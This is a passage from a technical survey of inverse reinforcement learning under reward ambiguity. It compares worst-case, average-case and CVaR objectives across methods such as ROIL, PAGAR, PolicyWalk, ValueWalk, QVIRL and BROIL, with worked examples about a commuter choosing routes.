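The visits d_π also obey linear constraints, so this is a linear program of moderate size. Averages of the listed rewards need no further constraints, because a convex function reaches its maximum over the convex hull of those rewards at one of the rewards themselves.

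This relies on the transition probabilities being known. If they are uncertain, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time) even for a single policy. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for another form of transition uncertainty. According to *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), even minimising the largest shortfall against a fixed baseline policy is NP-hard when transitions are uncertain, unless the transition probabilities under the baseline are known.

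### How much the demonstrations leave open

Lazzati and Metelli define a loss L(r, x) for each use of a learned reward, where x is the learner's output and r is a reward that might be the true one. For planning in a new environment, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. For imitation, the loss is the absolute difference between the return of x and the return of the policy it copies. If x is a number, such as an estimate of how much someone prefers one policy to another, the loss is the size of the error. If x is a reward, the loss can be its distance from r.

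In every case, the robust choice minimises the largest loss over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli call that smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task:

I = min over x of { max over r in F₁ of L(r, x) }.

The uninformativeness of demonstrations depends on the task as well as the data. In the loop example with two rewards, the commuter's demonstrations have an uninformativeness of 44.4 for choosing a route. For choosing a route in her old environment, it is 0, because the motorway is optimal there under both rewards.

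Skalse and colleagues proposed a test that counts ambiguity about the reward as harmful if even one feasible reward leads to a different decision, however small the resulting loss. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two feasible rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), where Δ is small. The first action is best under the first reward and the second action is best under the second, so the decisions differ. But always taking the first action loses nothing under the first reward and only Δ under the second.

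Mixing the two actions does slightly better. If the learner takes the first action with probability q and the second otherwise, the regrets are

1 − q under the first reward, and qΔ under the second.

The regrets under the two rewards are equal at q = 1/(1 + Δ), which gives a worst-case regret of Δ/(1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.1, the learner takes the first action about 91% of the time and has a worst-case regret of 0.09, compared with 0.1 if it always takes that action. Lazzati and Metelli's suggestion to mix the two actions equally appears to be a slip, because an equal mixture has a regret of 0.5 under the first reward, far worse than always taking the first action. They also give Δ as the uninformativeness, which is correct only if the learner may not randomise. Neither point affects their argument that a small disagreement between rewards need not matter.

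If the output is a reward rather than a policy, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, which is the reward whose greatest distance to any member of the set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli note that this centre can lie outside the set. For example, if only two rewards fit the demonstrations and distance is Euclidean, the centre is the midpoint between them, which does not fit the demonstrations.

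### Rob-ReL: estimating a preference

Lazzati and Metelli offer an algorithm for only some tasks. Rob-ReL estimates how much an agent prefers one given policy to another, but does not select a policy. It works with tasks of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The feedback can include demonstrations by experts who fall at most t short of optimal, comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and a new kind of feedback in which the agent compares the behaviour of two other agents.

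For a given reward, the difference in return between policies π₁ and π₂ is Σ [d₁(s,a) − d₂(s,a)] r(s,a), which is linear in r. Let m and M be its smallest and largest values over the feasible set. The true difference lies somewhere in between, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint:

x = (M + m)/2, with an error of at most (M − m)/2.

Finding m and M is a convex problem, even though it still involves the best achievable return. That return is a convex function of r, and a constraint requires it to be at most t above the demonstrator's return. Such a constraint is easy to handle, whereas regret was difficult because it required maximising a convex function. Rob-ReL alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting penalties for violated constraints, and solves a planning problem for each set of demonstrations at every step.

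Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and that Rob-ReL estimates the uninformativeness itself to within ε. For each policy that it has to estimate, the required number of recorded trajectories is at most of order

S·A·H⁵ / (ε²ξ²) × log(1/δ),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Learning the transitions of each demonstrator's environment takes up to about S times more. Halving ε quadruples the number of trajectories and also the bound on the number of iterations. Doubling the horizon at a fixed ε multiplies the trajectories by 32. These bounds are polynomial, which is reassuring, but H⁵ could be prohibitive for long tasks if the true cost is anywhere near it.

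The guarantee requires some reward to satisfy every constraint with slack of at least ξ. No policy can beat the best return, so a demonstration constraint with t = 0, which treats the expert as exactly optimal, has no slack. The guarantee therefore applies only if the user allows each demonstrator a positive shortfall.

In the accompanying experiment, an agent called Alice values three kinds of object on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. Lazzati and Metelli gave Rob-ReL six pieces of feedback consistent with her reward: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. Under the rewards that fit this feedback, the preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL output the midpoint, 0.2, with an error bound of 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could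 have been wrong by about 1.64 if it chose a reward at one end of the range and the truth was at the other.

The midpoint can at most halve the worst error, and the remaining range is wide. It includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback are not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. Someone who had to deploy one of the two could still use the range, because always steering right can lose at most 0.62 compared with steering left, while steering left can lose up to 1.02 compared with steering right. The experiment used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it illustrates the rule but does not test the sample bounds.

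### Methods that choose a policy

Doko and colleagues designed ROIL to produce a policy from recorded actions without trusting how often each state appears in the data. It considers every policy that copies the expert wherever there is a record and behaves in any way elsewhere. Call this set C. Any member could be the expert, so ROIL solves

min over π in C of { max over π′ in C and r in R of [J(π′; r) − J(π; r)] }.

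The rewards in R are weighted sums of k known features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. This objective lies between regret and shortfall because the rival is the best policy that agrees with the records. In its basic form, ROIL does not assume that the expert performs well, so it uses the demonstrations to narrow down only the policies, not the reward.

The limit on the weights makes the problem tractable. Each corner of the allowed set puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature, so k features give only 2k corners. With 20 features, ROIL needs 40 planning problems and one linear program. If each weight could range separately between −1 and 1, there would be about a million corners. Doko and colleagues note that, as far as is known, most other popular limits lead to NP-hard problems. The method does not address whether a limit chosen for speed also describes the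 expert's likely rewards.

If the records cover every state, only the expert's policy remains in C and ROIL recovers it. Missing even one state can remove any useful guarantee. In an example by Doko and colleagues, one action at the start leads to a state worth 1 per step and the other to a state worth −1. The data contain many records from the good state but none from the start. ROIL chooses between the two actions with equal probability because the reward could have either sign. A method that matched how often the expert visits each state would go to the good state, since it appears often in the data. ROIL can also use this information if the user adds a constraint that plausible experts' feature totals lie within ε of the recorded ones. The shortfall is then at most ε plus the largest error in the recorded totals.

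Doko and colleagues also tested ROIL-P, a less cautious version that assumes the expert is nearly optimal. It draws random weights and keeps the 10% under which the expert does best. The worst case then covers only the remaining rewards and their averages, so the bound is weaker than one covering all plausible rewards.

The experiments compared these methods with LPAL, GAIL and plain copying on a 40 × 40 grid with coloured squares as features, over ten random seeds. LPAL did very well when the data came from the expert's own trajectories. When a random policy chose the states and the expert only supplied the actions, LPAL and the other visit-matching methods did badly, while ROIL worked in both settings. Basic ROIL could be quite conservative with little data, and discarding implausible rewards improved it significantly. The dynamics stayed the same throughout, so the results support using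 ROIL to protect against skewed data but do not show how well it works when the environment changes.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimise regret against the best policy and use neural networks to approximate every part. Their method is called PAGAR. They are less worried about ambiguity as such than about a best-fitting reward that misrepresents the task. PAGAR therefore keeps every reward under which the best policy outperforms the demonstrations by at most a chosen margin, and it trains three networks in a loop:

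- an antagonist policy learns to do as well as possible under the current reward, as a stand-in for the best policy;
- a protagonist policy, the one that PAGAR will deploy, also learns to do well under that reward, from its own experience and the antagonist's;
- the reward then shifts to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if it no longer fits the demonstrations well enough.

The margin controls how cautious the method is. With a small margin, PAGAR considers only the rewards that fit the demonstrations best and behaves much like ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With an unlimited margin, it would consider every reward, and no policy does well under all of them. Zhou and Li treat the margin as a setting to tune by trial and error.

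Zhou and Li prove that the protagonist will be acceptable for the task under two conditions. Roughly, the rewards in the set that match the task must separate good policies from bad ones clearly enough, and some policy close to the demonstrations must have low regret under every reward in the set. A user can't check either condition directly, because nobody knows which rewards match the task. Zhou and Li expect the first condition to hold more easily when the only outcomes are success and failure, as in reaching a target.

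Their first tests of this kind used small mazes in which the agent sees only the area just in front of it. With ten demonstrations, versions of PAGAR built on GAIL and on a related method, VAIL, learned good policies in fewer training steps than the originals. With one demonstration, the VAIL version kept a clear lead. Zhou and Li then took ten demonstrations from one maze and trained in three others with different layouts, where PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and a third method. On simulated robots that learned from fixed data, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score from 80.8 to 92.9 for a half-cheetah, from 113.3 to 121 for an ant and from 106.9 to 111.2 for a hopper, while a walker's score stayed at 108.4. Each figure averages only four runs, and the half-cheetah baseline had a spread of 17.6, so that robot's gain is uncertain.

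The scores measure return under each environment's own reward, and they suggest that training against many rewards helps in practice. But PAGAR does not provide the worst-case bound, because gradient steps can miss the most damaging reward for the same reason that a climb from the middle of the loop example can end at the wrong corner. Low regret on the rewards the search found is therefore only encouraging evidence that the worst-case regret is low.

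### Is the worst case too cautious?

Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case methods, including their own robust framework, can be too conservative. The loop example supports this objection. If the two rewards are equally likely, always taking the motorway has an average regret of 40, while the minimax policy has a regret of 44.4 whichever reward is true. The minimax policy therefore adds 4.4 to the average regret in order to avoid a possible loss of 80.

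Minimax regret is cautious only where the demonstrations leave it unclear which choice is better. If the motorway closes and the commuter is a softmax expert, the town road is better under every feasible reward, so the minimax policy always takes it and has a worst-case regret of zero.

A large worst-case value is also useful information. In the loop example, the value of 44.4 means that no policy can guarantee a smaller loss from these demonstrations alone. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback in such cases, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more is available. Asking the commuter whether she likes her job would help a great deal, but a best-case method that chose the motorway would have given the user no reason to ask.

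This reply seems right, but it depends on the bound that defines F₁. If V(office) can range from −20 to 20 instead of −10 to 10, the smallest worst-case regret rises from 44.4 to 89.7, even though the commuter's demonstrations are the same. The user can therefore treat the figure as a warning about the demonstrations only if they had a good reason for choosing the bound.

The reply does not answer the part of the objection that concerns plausibility. A reward affects the minimax policy in the same way whether it is plausible or barely conceivable. Even if the user thought there was only one chance in a thousand that the commuter likes driving, the minimax policy would still keep her circling on eight mornings out of nine. Discarding implausible rewards, as ROIL-P does, is a crude correction, because each reward counts either fully or not at all. A finer correction has to weight the rewards.

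## On average: minimise the expected loss

Averaging methods give each feasible reward r a weight w(r) and solve

min over π in Π of ∫ w(r) Reg(π; r) dr, with the integral over all r in F.

An implausible reward then has little influence on the policy. In the loop example, suppose the planner assigns probability p to the commuter liking driving and 1 − p to her liking her job. Always taking the motorway has an average regret of 80p and always circling has an average regret of 100(1 − p), so the motorway is better whenever p is below 5/9. When p is 0.001, the motorway's average regret is 0.08. The minimax policy has an average regret of 44.4 for every value of p.

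### One mean reward is enough

The integral seems to require a separate planning problem for every reward, but choosing the policy takes only one. Splitting the regret into its two parts gives

∫ w(r) Reg(π; r) dr = ∫ w(r) max J′(π′; r) dr − ∫ w(r) J′(π; r) dr.

The first integral is the same for every π, so it has no effect on the choice. The second is simple because return is linear in the reward. Write d′(s,a) for the policy's expected discounted visits, this time in the target environment. Then

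∫ w(r) J′(π; r) dr = Σ d′(s,a) ∫ w(r) r(s,a) dr = J′(π; r̄), where r̄ = ∫ w(r) r dr.

The policy with the smallest average regret is therefore the one with the highest return under r̄. If the weights add up to 1, r̄ is the mean reward. Otherwise it is a positive multiple of the mean, which ranks policies the same way.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved this for any probability distribution over rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli extend it to target environments with a budget. Lazzati and Metelli's statement of the result omits the factor r from the formula for r̄, so the formula as written gives a single number, the total weight. Their next formula includes r.

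Suppose the two commuters in the loop example are equally likely. The motorway has a reward of −9 for one commuter and 9 for the other, so its mean is 0. The side roads have rewards of −10 and 8, with a mean of −1, and each step at the office has rewards of 1 and −1, with a mean of 0. Under this mean reward, the motorway returns 0 and circling returns −10, so the planner takes the motorway. The average regret is 40 for the motorway and 50 for circling, the same difference of 10 as between their returns.

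The mean reward does not depend on the target environment, so a user can compute it once and plan again whenever the roads change. But a policy's regret under the mean reward can understate its average regret. The motorway is optimal under the mean reward, so its regret there is 0, although its average regret over the two rewards is 40. Calculating that average also requires the first integral, which needs the best return under each reward separately.

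The weights must also make the integrals finite. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the rewards can't all have the same weight, because the feasible set is unbounded.

### Weights from a prior and the data

Ramachandran and Amir derive the weights from probability theory. The user first states a prior p(r), as when looking for the most probable reward. If most states probably have negligible rewards, the prior can be a bell curve centred on zero. If a few goal states probably have high rewards and the rest have low ones, the prior can peak at both ends of the range.

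For a softmax expert, the likelihood p(D | r) of the demonstrations D is a product over the recorded choices:

p(D | r) = Π exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/β),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in state s, and Q is the optimal long-run value under r. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D),

which serves as the weight w(r). Because the expert is noisy and the record finite, the posterior covers more than the feasible set. It gives some weight to rewards that explain the data badly.

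Suppose the observer records 20 mornings, and the expert takes the motorway on 16, the town road on 3 and the coast road on 1, with β = 1. One candidate reward puts the town and coast roads each 1 below the motorway in long-run value. Another puts the town road 1.67 below and the coast road 2.77 below. The record is about 16 times as likely under the second, so if the two had equal prior probability and were the only candidates, the second would have a posterior probability of 94%.

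The likelihood does not depend on how much the commuter likes her office, so the posterior odds between liking the job and liking driving stay equal to the prior odds, no matter how many mornings the observer records.

### Sampling the posterior

The posterior mean rarely has a formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a Markov chain, a random walk designed to visit each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of rewards:

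1. Start at a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Compute the long-run value of every action under the new reward, assuming the current policy. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, update the policy.
4. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
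5. Repeat from step 2, then average the rewards visited.

Only ratios of posterior probabilities matter, so the walk never needs p(D), which would be hard to compute.

Computing the likelihood takes the most work because it depends on optimal long-run values, and finding these means solving a planning problem. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the standard procedure, in which the algorithm solves this problem again for each sample. PolicyWalk saves some work by starting from the previous policy, which is usually almost right. But a small step produces a reward much like the last one, so it takes many steps to get as much information as a few independent samples would give.

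Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior on N states, the number of steps needs to grow only as N² if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. That seems too generous, because behaviour depends on the size of the rewards relative to the noise β. Smaller rewards with the same β describe an expert who acts more randomly. If β also shrinks, to keep the expert equally competent, the bound grows exponentially in N.

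Ramachandran and Amir generated random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect experts, one that had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policy based on the posterior mean lost less return.

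Michini and How (2012) cut the cost by concentrating the computation on states near the demonstrations. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead reversed the order of the calculation. Going from a reward to optimal values requires planning, but going back takes one line:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

with the maximum over the actions a′ in the next state. Their sampler, ValueWalk, therefore proposes the values Q and derives the reward from them. The proposed values give the likelihood directly and the derived reward gives the prior, with a correction for how the formula stretches or squeezes volumes. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use the slope of the posterior to make long jumps that still land on plausible values.

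Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds of computing per effective sample, which counts correlated samples as the smaller number of independent ones that they are worth. They also gave PolicyWalk the same slope-based jumps, which separates the two improvements:

| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with slope-based jumps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
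| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

ValueWalk is about 4 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk on the smallest grid and 320 times as fast on the largest. On the largest grid, better jumps account for a factor of 13 and the reversed calculation for a further factor of 24. The two methods produced matching samples on the smallest grid, so the speed did not come from a cruder approximation.

The samples preserve ambiguity that a single fitted reward would hide. In the small grid, the task ended at a goal worth 10, but the posterior allowed the goal's reward to be either positive or mildly negative, because an expert who hurries to the goal may like it or may dislike everywhere else. The samples also linked the two explanations, since the goal's reward was negative only when other states had negative rewards too.

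Sampling remains slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) took 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL fits a bell-shaped distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. However, it keeps only one estimate of the long-run values, which makes its rewards look far more certain than they are.

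In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) try to combine that speed with an estimate of the uncertainty. Their method, QVIRL, uses a neural network that outputs a mean and a spread for each long-run value, along with the correlations between values. The one-line formula then gives an approximate distribution over rewards. They train the network to predict the expert's actions, with a penalty for departing from the prior.

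Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five short demonstrations per grid. The true reward lay inside the method's 90% range in 90% of states for QVIRL, 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, planning with the mean reward scored 70.8 for QVIRL and 75.4 for ValueWalk. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations, scoring about as well as IQ-Learn, a strong method that fits only one value function. These are good results for the approximation, but each policy acted in the same environment that its demonstrations came from.

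### When the mean disagrees with the expert

Choi and Kim object that planning with the posterior mean can contradict the demonstrations. This could not happen if the learner knew an optimal expert's policy exactly, because a policy with the highest return under each of several rewards also has the highest return under their average. But a posterior based on a noisy expert gives weight to rewards under which the demonstrated actions were mistakes, and these rewards can shift the mean enough to make other actions optimal.

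Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in the others. The first action is therefore best in every state, and the demonstrations show it in every state. The learner has to estimate only the two end rewards, but planning with the posterior mean still picks the wrong action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it also picks the wrong action in the next state. The most probable reward gives the right policy in both cases.

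The prior is partly responsible. Choi and Kim centred a bell curve on each true reward but restricted rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The curves are wide, with a standard deviation of 1, so cutting them to this range moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Before seeing any data, the learner therefore expects the two ends to be almost equally good.

In their larger tests, on grids of 576 and 1,024 states with the correct prior, the sampled mean reward lost 0.50 to 2.21 in return, and the most probable reward lost 0.16 to 0.77. The most probable reward did better in all four settings where both methods produced a result, though only one gap was large. Unfinished sampling could explain part of the difference. The tests measured performance in the expert's own environment, where a reward that reproduces the demonstrations has an advantage, so they don't show which reward is better to plan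 with after the dynamics change.

### Between the average and the worst case

A policy with a low average loss can still do very badly under a few rewards. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this as the mean loss over a chosen fraction of cases, those with the highest losses. Suppose four equally likely rewards give a policy losses of 0, 0, 1 and 4. The mean loss is 1.25, while CVaR is 2.5 for the worst half of cases and 4 for the worst quarter. Making the fraction smaller moves CVaR from the average loss towards the worst-case loss.

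If the share does not match a whole number of cases, CVaR counts part of one. The worst third here consists of the loss of 4 and a third of the case with loss 1, which gives 3.25. For a share ρ and a random loss L, one formula covers every case:

CVaR = min over σ of { σ + E[max(L − σ, 0)] / ρ }.

For example, with ρ = 1/2 and σ = 1, only the loss of 4 exceeds σ. The expected excess is 0.75, which gives 1 + 0.75/0.5 = 2.5.

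Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use CVaR to let the user choose how cautious to be. A car that meets an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford a mistake. Their method, BROIL, minimises

κ × mean loss + (1 − κ) × CVaR,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. Setting κ = 1 gives the ordinary average and κ = 0 considers only the tail. The loss can be the negative of the return or the shortfall against the demonstrator.

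Given N rewards r₁ to r_N sampled from the posterior, this is a linear program. Its variables are the expected visits d′(s,a), the number σ and one number zᵢ for each reward. The program minimises

κ Σ Lᵢ/N + (1 − κ) [σ + Σ zᵢ/(ρN)]

subject to zᵢ ≥ 0, zᵢ ≥ Lᵢ − σ and Lᵢ = bᵢ − Σ d′(s,a) rᵢ(s,a), together with the usual linear conditions that make the visits consistent with the dynamics. The constant bᵢ is 0 if the loss is the negative return and the demonstrator's return if it is the shortfall. One could also set bᵢ to the best return under rᵢ, which would make the loss the regret, at the cost of N extra planning problems. Dividing the visits to each action by the total visits to the state gives the policy. (In the paper's appendix, the expanded program has the wrong sign in front of the z terms, which would leave it without a finite solution. The main text has the sign right.)

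Brown and colleagues solved this program for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. Sampling the rewards beforehand can take much longer.

### Why the mean reward no longer suffices

The proof for the average worked because the weight on each reward did not depend on the policy. With CVaR, the policy determines which rewards fall in the worst share. Always taking the motorway does badly under the reward where the commuter likes driving, and always circling does badly under the one where she likes her job.

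With two equally likely rewards, the worst half is whichever reward gives the larger regret, so minimising CVaR over that half gives the minimax policy, which chooses the motorway with probability 5/9. No single reward would lead a planner to that policy. Under the mean reward, the planner always chooses the motorway. If we instead average the rewards with a weight of 5/9 on the expert liking driving, both routes return 0, so the planner has no reason to prefer any particular mix.

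In this example, the minimax policy remains best until κ reaches 8/9, when the best policy switches directly to always taking the motorway. A larger set of rewards usually gives more policies in between.

CVaR also handles the implausible reward that caused problems for the minimax policy. If there is one chance in a thousand that the commuter likes driving, she likes her job in almost all of the worst tenth of cases. Always taking the motorway is still the best choice, with a mean regret of 0.8 in that tenth. Hedging is better only if the user considers less than the worst 0.18% of cases.

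### What caution buys in experiments

In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and defined the tail as the worst 1%. The average-case policy never replaces anything. The most cautious policy always replaces parts in the oldest of the four states and sometimes does so in the middle two. Policies between these two had a slightly lower expected return but did much better in the tail. The tail contains only 20 sampled rewards, so its estimated mean could be quite noisy.

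A second experiment used a grid of white and red cells with one demonstration, which stayed on white. The demonstration suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much, and it doesn't visit some states from which the shortest path to the exit crosses red. From those states, the average-case policy takes the shortest path. The most cautious policy based on the shortfall avoids red entirely, because crossing it would leave the policy far behind the demonstrator if red carries a large penalty. The most cautious policy based on return crosses one red cell, because white cells may carry a penalty too and a long detour crosses many of them.

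Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beat maximum entropy and the worst-case method LPAL on both expected return and tail performance. They evaluated every policy under the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, which gave BROIL an advantage. The results therefore show how much the other methods lose if that posterior is right.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up that uses gradient training, explains that a policy whose shortfall against the demonstrator has low risk imitates the demonstrator where the posterior is uncertain. Where the posterior leaves little doubt that a state is good or bad, the policy can outperform the demonstrator by visiting that state more or less often. The paper also considers the entropic risk measure, (1/θ) log E[exp(θL)], which is smooth and so easier for gradient methods to optimise. For the four losses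 above, this measure is 2.7 at θ = 1. It moves towards the mean as θ shrinks and towards the largest loss as θ grows.

The 2026 grid experiments suggest that the benefit of caution can be small. With ValueWalk's samples, optimising the worst tenth instead of the mean raised the worst-tenth score from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the expected score from 112.1 to 107.7. The two policies scored about the same under the true reward (75.8 and 75.4). With QVIRL's approximate posterior, the cautious policy hardly improved the worst-tenth score, and its score under the true reward was 66.9, down from 70.8. The tail of a distribution is the hardest part to approximate, so optimising the tail of a poor approximation may lower the return without adding much safety.

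### Rare disasters and the choice of prior

One objection to averaging is that it hides rare disasters. Suppose one policy has a regret of 1 under each of 1,000 equally likely rewards, and another has a regret of 0 under 999 of them and 1,000 under the last. Both have an average regret of 1, but many people would refuse the second. CVaR distinguishes them, since the mean regret over the worst 1% of rewards is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

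A Bayesian can reply that the reward already measures how bad an outcome is. If a regret of 1,000 is a thousand times as bad as a regret of 1, the two policies are equally good, and adding extra caution would count the disaster twice. Someone who still prefers the first policy has probably set the regret for the disaster too low.

This reply is convincing when all the losses are on the same scale, but the candidate rewards may have different scales. An optimal expert's behaviour does not reveal the scale of her reward. Suppose we double the reward under which the commuter likes driving and keep the two rewards equally likely. The motorway's average regret rises from 40 to 80 while circling stays at 50, so the recommendation switches to circling. A softmax expert's mistakes do reveal the scale, but only relative to the noise β, which the user usually has to assume. Limiting tail losses therefore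 seems reasonable when the scale is uncertain, although CVaR also depends on the scale because it compares losses across rewards.

The other objection is that the answer depends on the prior. Bayesians usually reply that enough data will outweigh any reasonable prior. This is true for how much the commuter prefers the town road to the coast road, but not for whether she likes her job, because the likelihood of the data is the same either way. Whether she likes her job is the question that matters once the town road loops. A uniform prior does not avoid the problem, since Lazzati and Metelli show that it can favour some policies over others.

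A better reply is that best-case and worst-case methods also depend on a choice that the data cannot justify. A best-case method depends on its selection rule, and a worst-case method on the bound around its set of rewards. With a prior, it is easy to test how much the assumption matters. In the loop example, the method recommends the motorway whenever p, the chance that she likes driving, is below 5/9, so two people who put p at 10% and 50% can agree on the policy.

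If the plausible values of p fall on both sides of 5/9, it makes sense to collect different data, and a posterior can help to choose what to observe. In a simulated moon-landing task, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) used QVIRL's uncertainty to pick the starting points for further demonstrations, and QVIRL learned substantially better than with random starting points. For the commuter, one morning with the loop in place would almost settle the question, because under the softmax model she would almost certainly take the motorway if she likes her job and circle if she likes driving. More mornings on the old roads would not help, wherever they started.

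## When the three objectives agree and when they differ

The choice between the three objectives matters only if no single policy is optimal in the target environment under every feasible reward. If such a policy exists, it has zero regret whichever reward is true, so it minimises both worst-case and average regret, whatever bound or prior the user has chosen.

### An optimal expert in a familiar environment

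Suppose the learner knows an optimal expert's policy exactly and will act in the expert's own environment. The expert's policy is optimal under every feasible reward, by the definition of feasible, so its largest regret and its average regret are both zero. Regret is never negative, so no other policy can do better on the worst-case or average-case objective. A policy that differs from the expert's in a state she visits is suboptimal under some feasible rewards, so it does worse on both objectives unless the bound or the weights exclude those rewards.

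A best-case learner may also copy the expert, but the objective does not require it, because every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes a selection rule that avoids this problem. The user names a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, and the rule selects the feasible reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's. The all-zero reward has no gap, so the rule does not select it if another feasible reward has a positive gap. In language model fine-tuning, the pretrained model can serve as the baseline.

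An optimal expert's policy also remains the right choice in some new settings. If the transitions and the discount factor stay the same and a new constraint still permits her policy, it is still optimal, because it was already at least as good as every other policy. A new start state makes no difference either, as long as the expert visits it.

All of this requires knowing the expert's policy exactly. With only a finite record of her behavior, the average-case policy can differ from the expert's even in her own environment, as in Choi and Kim's five-state example.

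### The shaping argument for noisy experts

Entropy-regularised and softmax experts who visit every state reveal more. Take any two rewards r₁ and r₂ that fit such an expert, and let V₁ and V₂ be their value functions. Both rewards contain the same advantage term, which depends only on how often the expert takes each action. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′), where Φ = V₂ − V₁.

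Now add up this difference along the path of any policy π. Step t contributes γᵗ E[Φ(sₜ)] − γᵗ⁺¹ E[Φ(sₜ₊₁)], and the second part cancels the first part of the next step. After T steps, only Φ(s₀) − γᵀ E[Φ(s_T)] remains. The last term shrinks to zero as T grows, because Φ takes finitely many values and γ is below 1. Therefore

J(π; r₂) = J(π; r₁) + Φ(s₀) for every policy π.

Regret is the difference between two returns, so Φ(s₀) cancels and every policy has the same regret under r₂ as under r₁. For each policy, the smallest, largest and average regret over the feasible set are therefore equal. All three objectives lead to the same policy, and its regret is zero.

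This result still holds under a new cost constraint. Whether a policy stays within the budget depends on the costs and the transitions, not on the reward, so the same policies are permitted under r₁ and r₂. A new start state only replaces Φ(s₀) with Φ at the new start, which is again the same for every policy.

For example, if a commuter takes the motorway on 80% of mornings, the town road on 15% and the coast road on 5%, all three objectives recommend taking the motorway every morning. Copying her instead would lower expected return by 0.15 × 1.67 + 0.05 × 2.77 = 0.39 under every feasible reward. If a new rule lets her use the motorway with probability at most one half, all three objectives recommend using it half the time and the town road the rest of the time. These recommendations are based only on the reward. If the commuter enjoys variety for its own sake, which is one reading of the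 entropy bonus, she would lose something by always taking the motorway.

Lazzati and Metelli prove a related result for all three models of the expert. They average the feasible rewards, using weights they choose, and show that planning with this average in the expert's environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. For noisy experts, their proof uses the same shaping argument.

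The three objectives still select the same policy even if the user doesn't know how noisy the expert is. Doubling the assumed λ or β doubles every advantage, and so doubles every policy's regret. A policy with zero regret still has zero regret, but the user no longer knows how much a worse policy would lose.

A change in the transitions or the discount factor does break the argument. With new transitions p′ and a new discount factor γ′, the difference between the two returns becomes

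J′(π; r₂) − J′(π; r₁) = Φ(s₀) + Σ d′(s,a) [γ′ Σ p′(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)],

where d′(s,a) again counts the policy's discounted visits in the target environment. The bracket is zero for any action that works as before, so only policies that use a changed action can gain or lose.

When the town road loops back home, switching from the reward of the commuter who likes her job to the reward of the commuter who likes driving gives Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(office) = −20. The bracket for the town road is 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 × (−20) = 18. A driver who circles for ever takes that road a discounted total of 10 times, so her return rises by 180, from −100 to 80. A driver who takes the motorway never uses the changed road, so her return is 0 under both rewards.

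A new discount factor changes every bracket but doesn't necessarily change the choice. The commuter's original roads all reach the office after one step, so the extra term is the same for each. If the coast road took two steps, its extra term could differ, and the feasible rewards could rank the roads differently.

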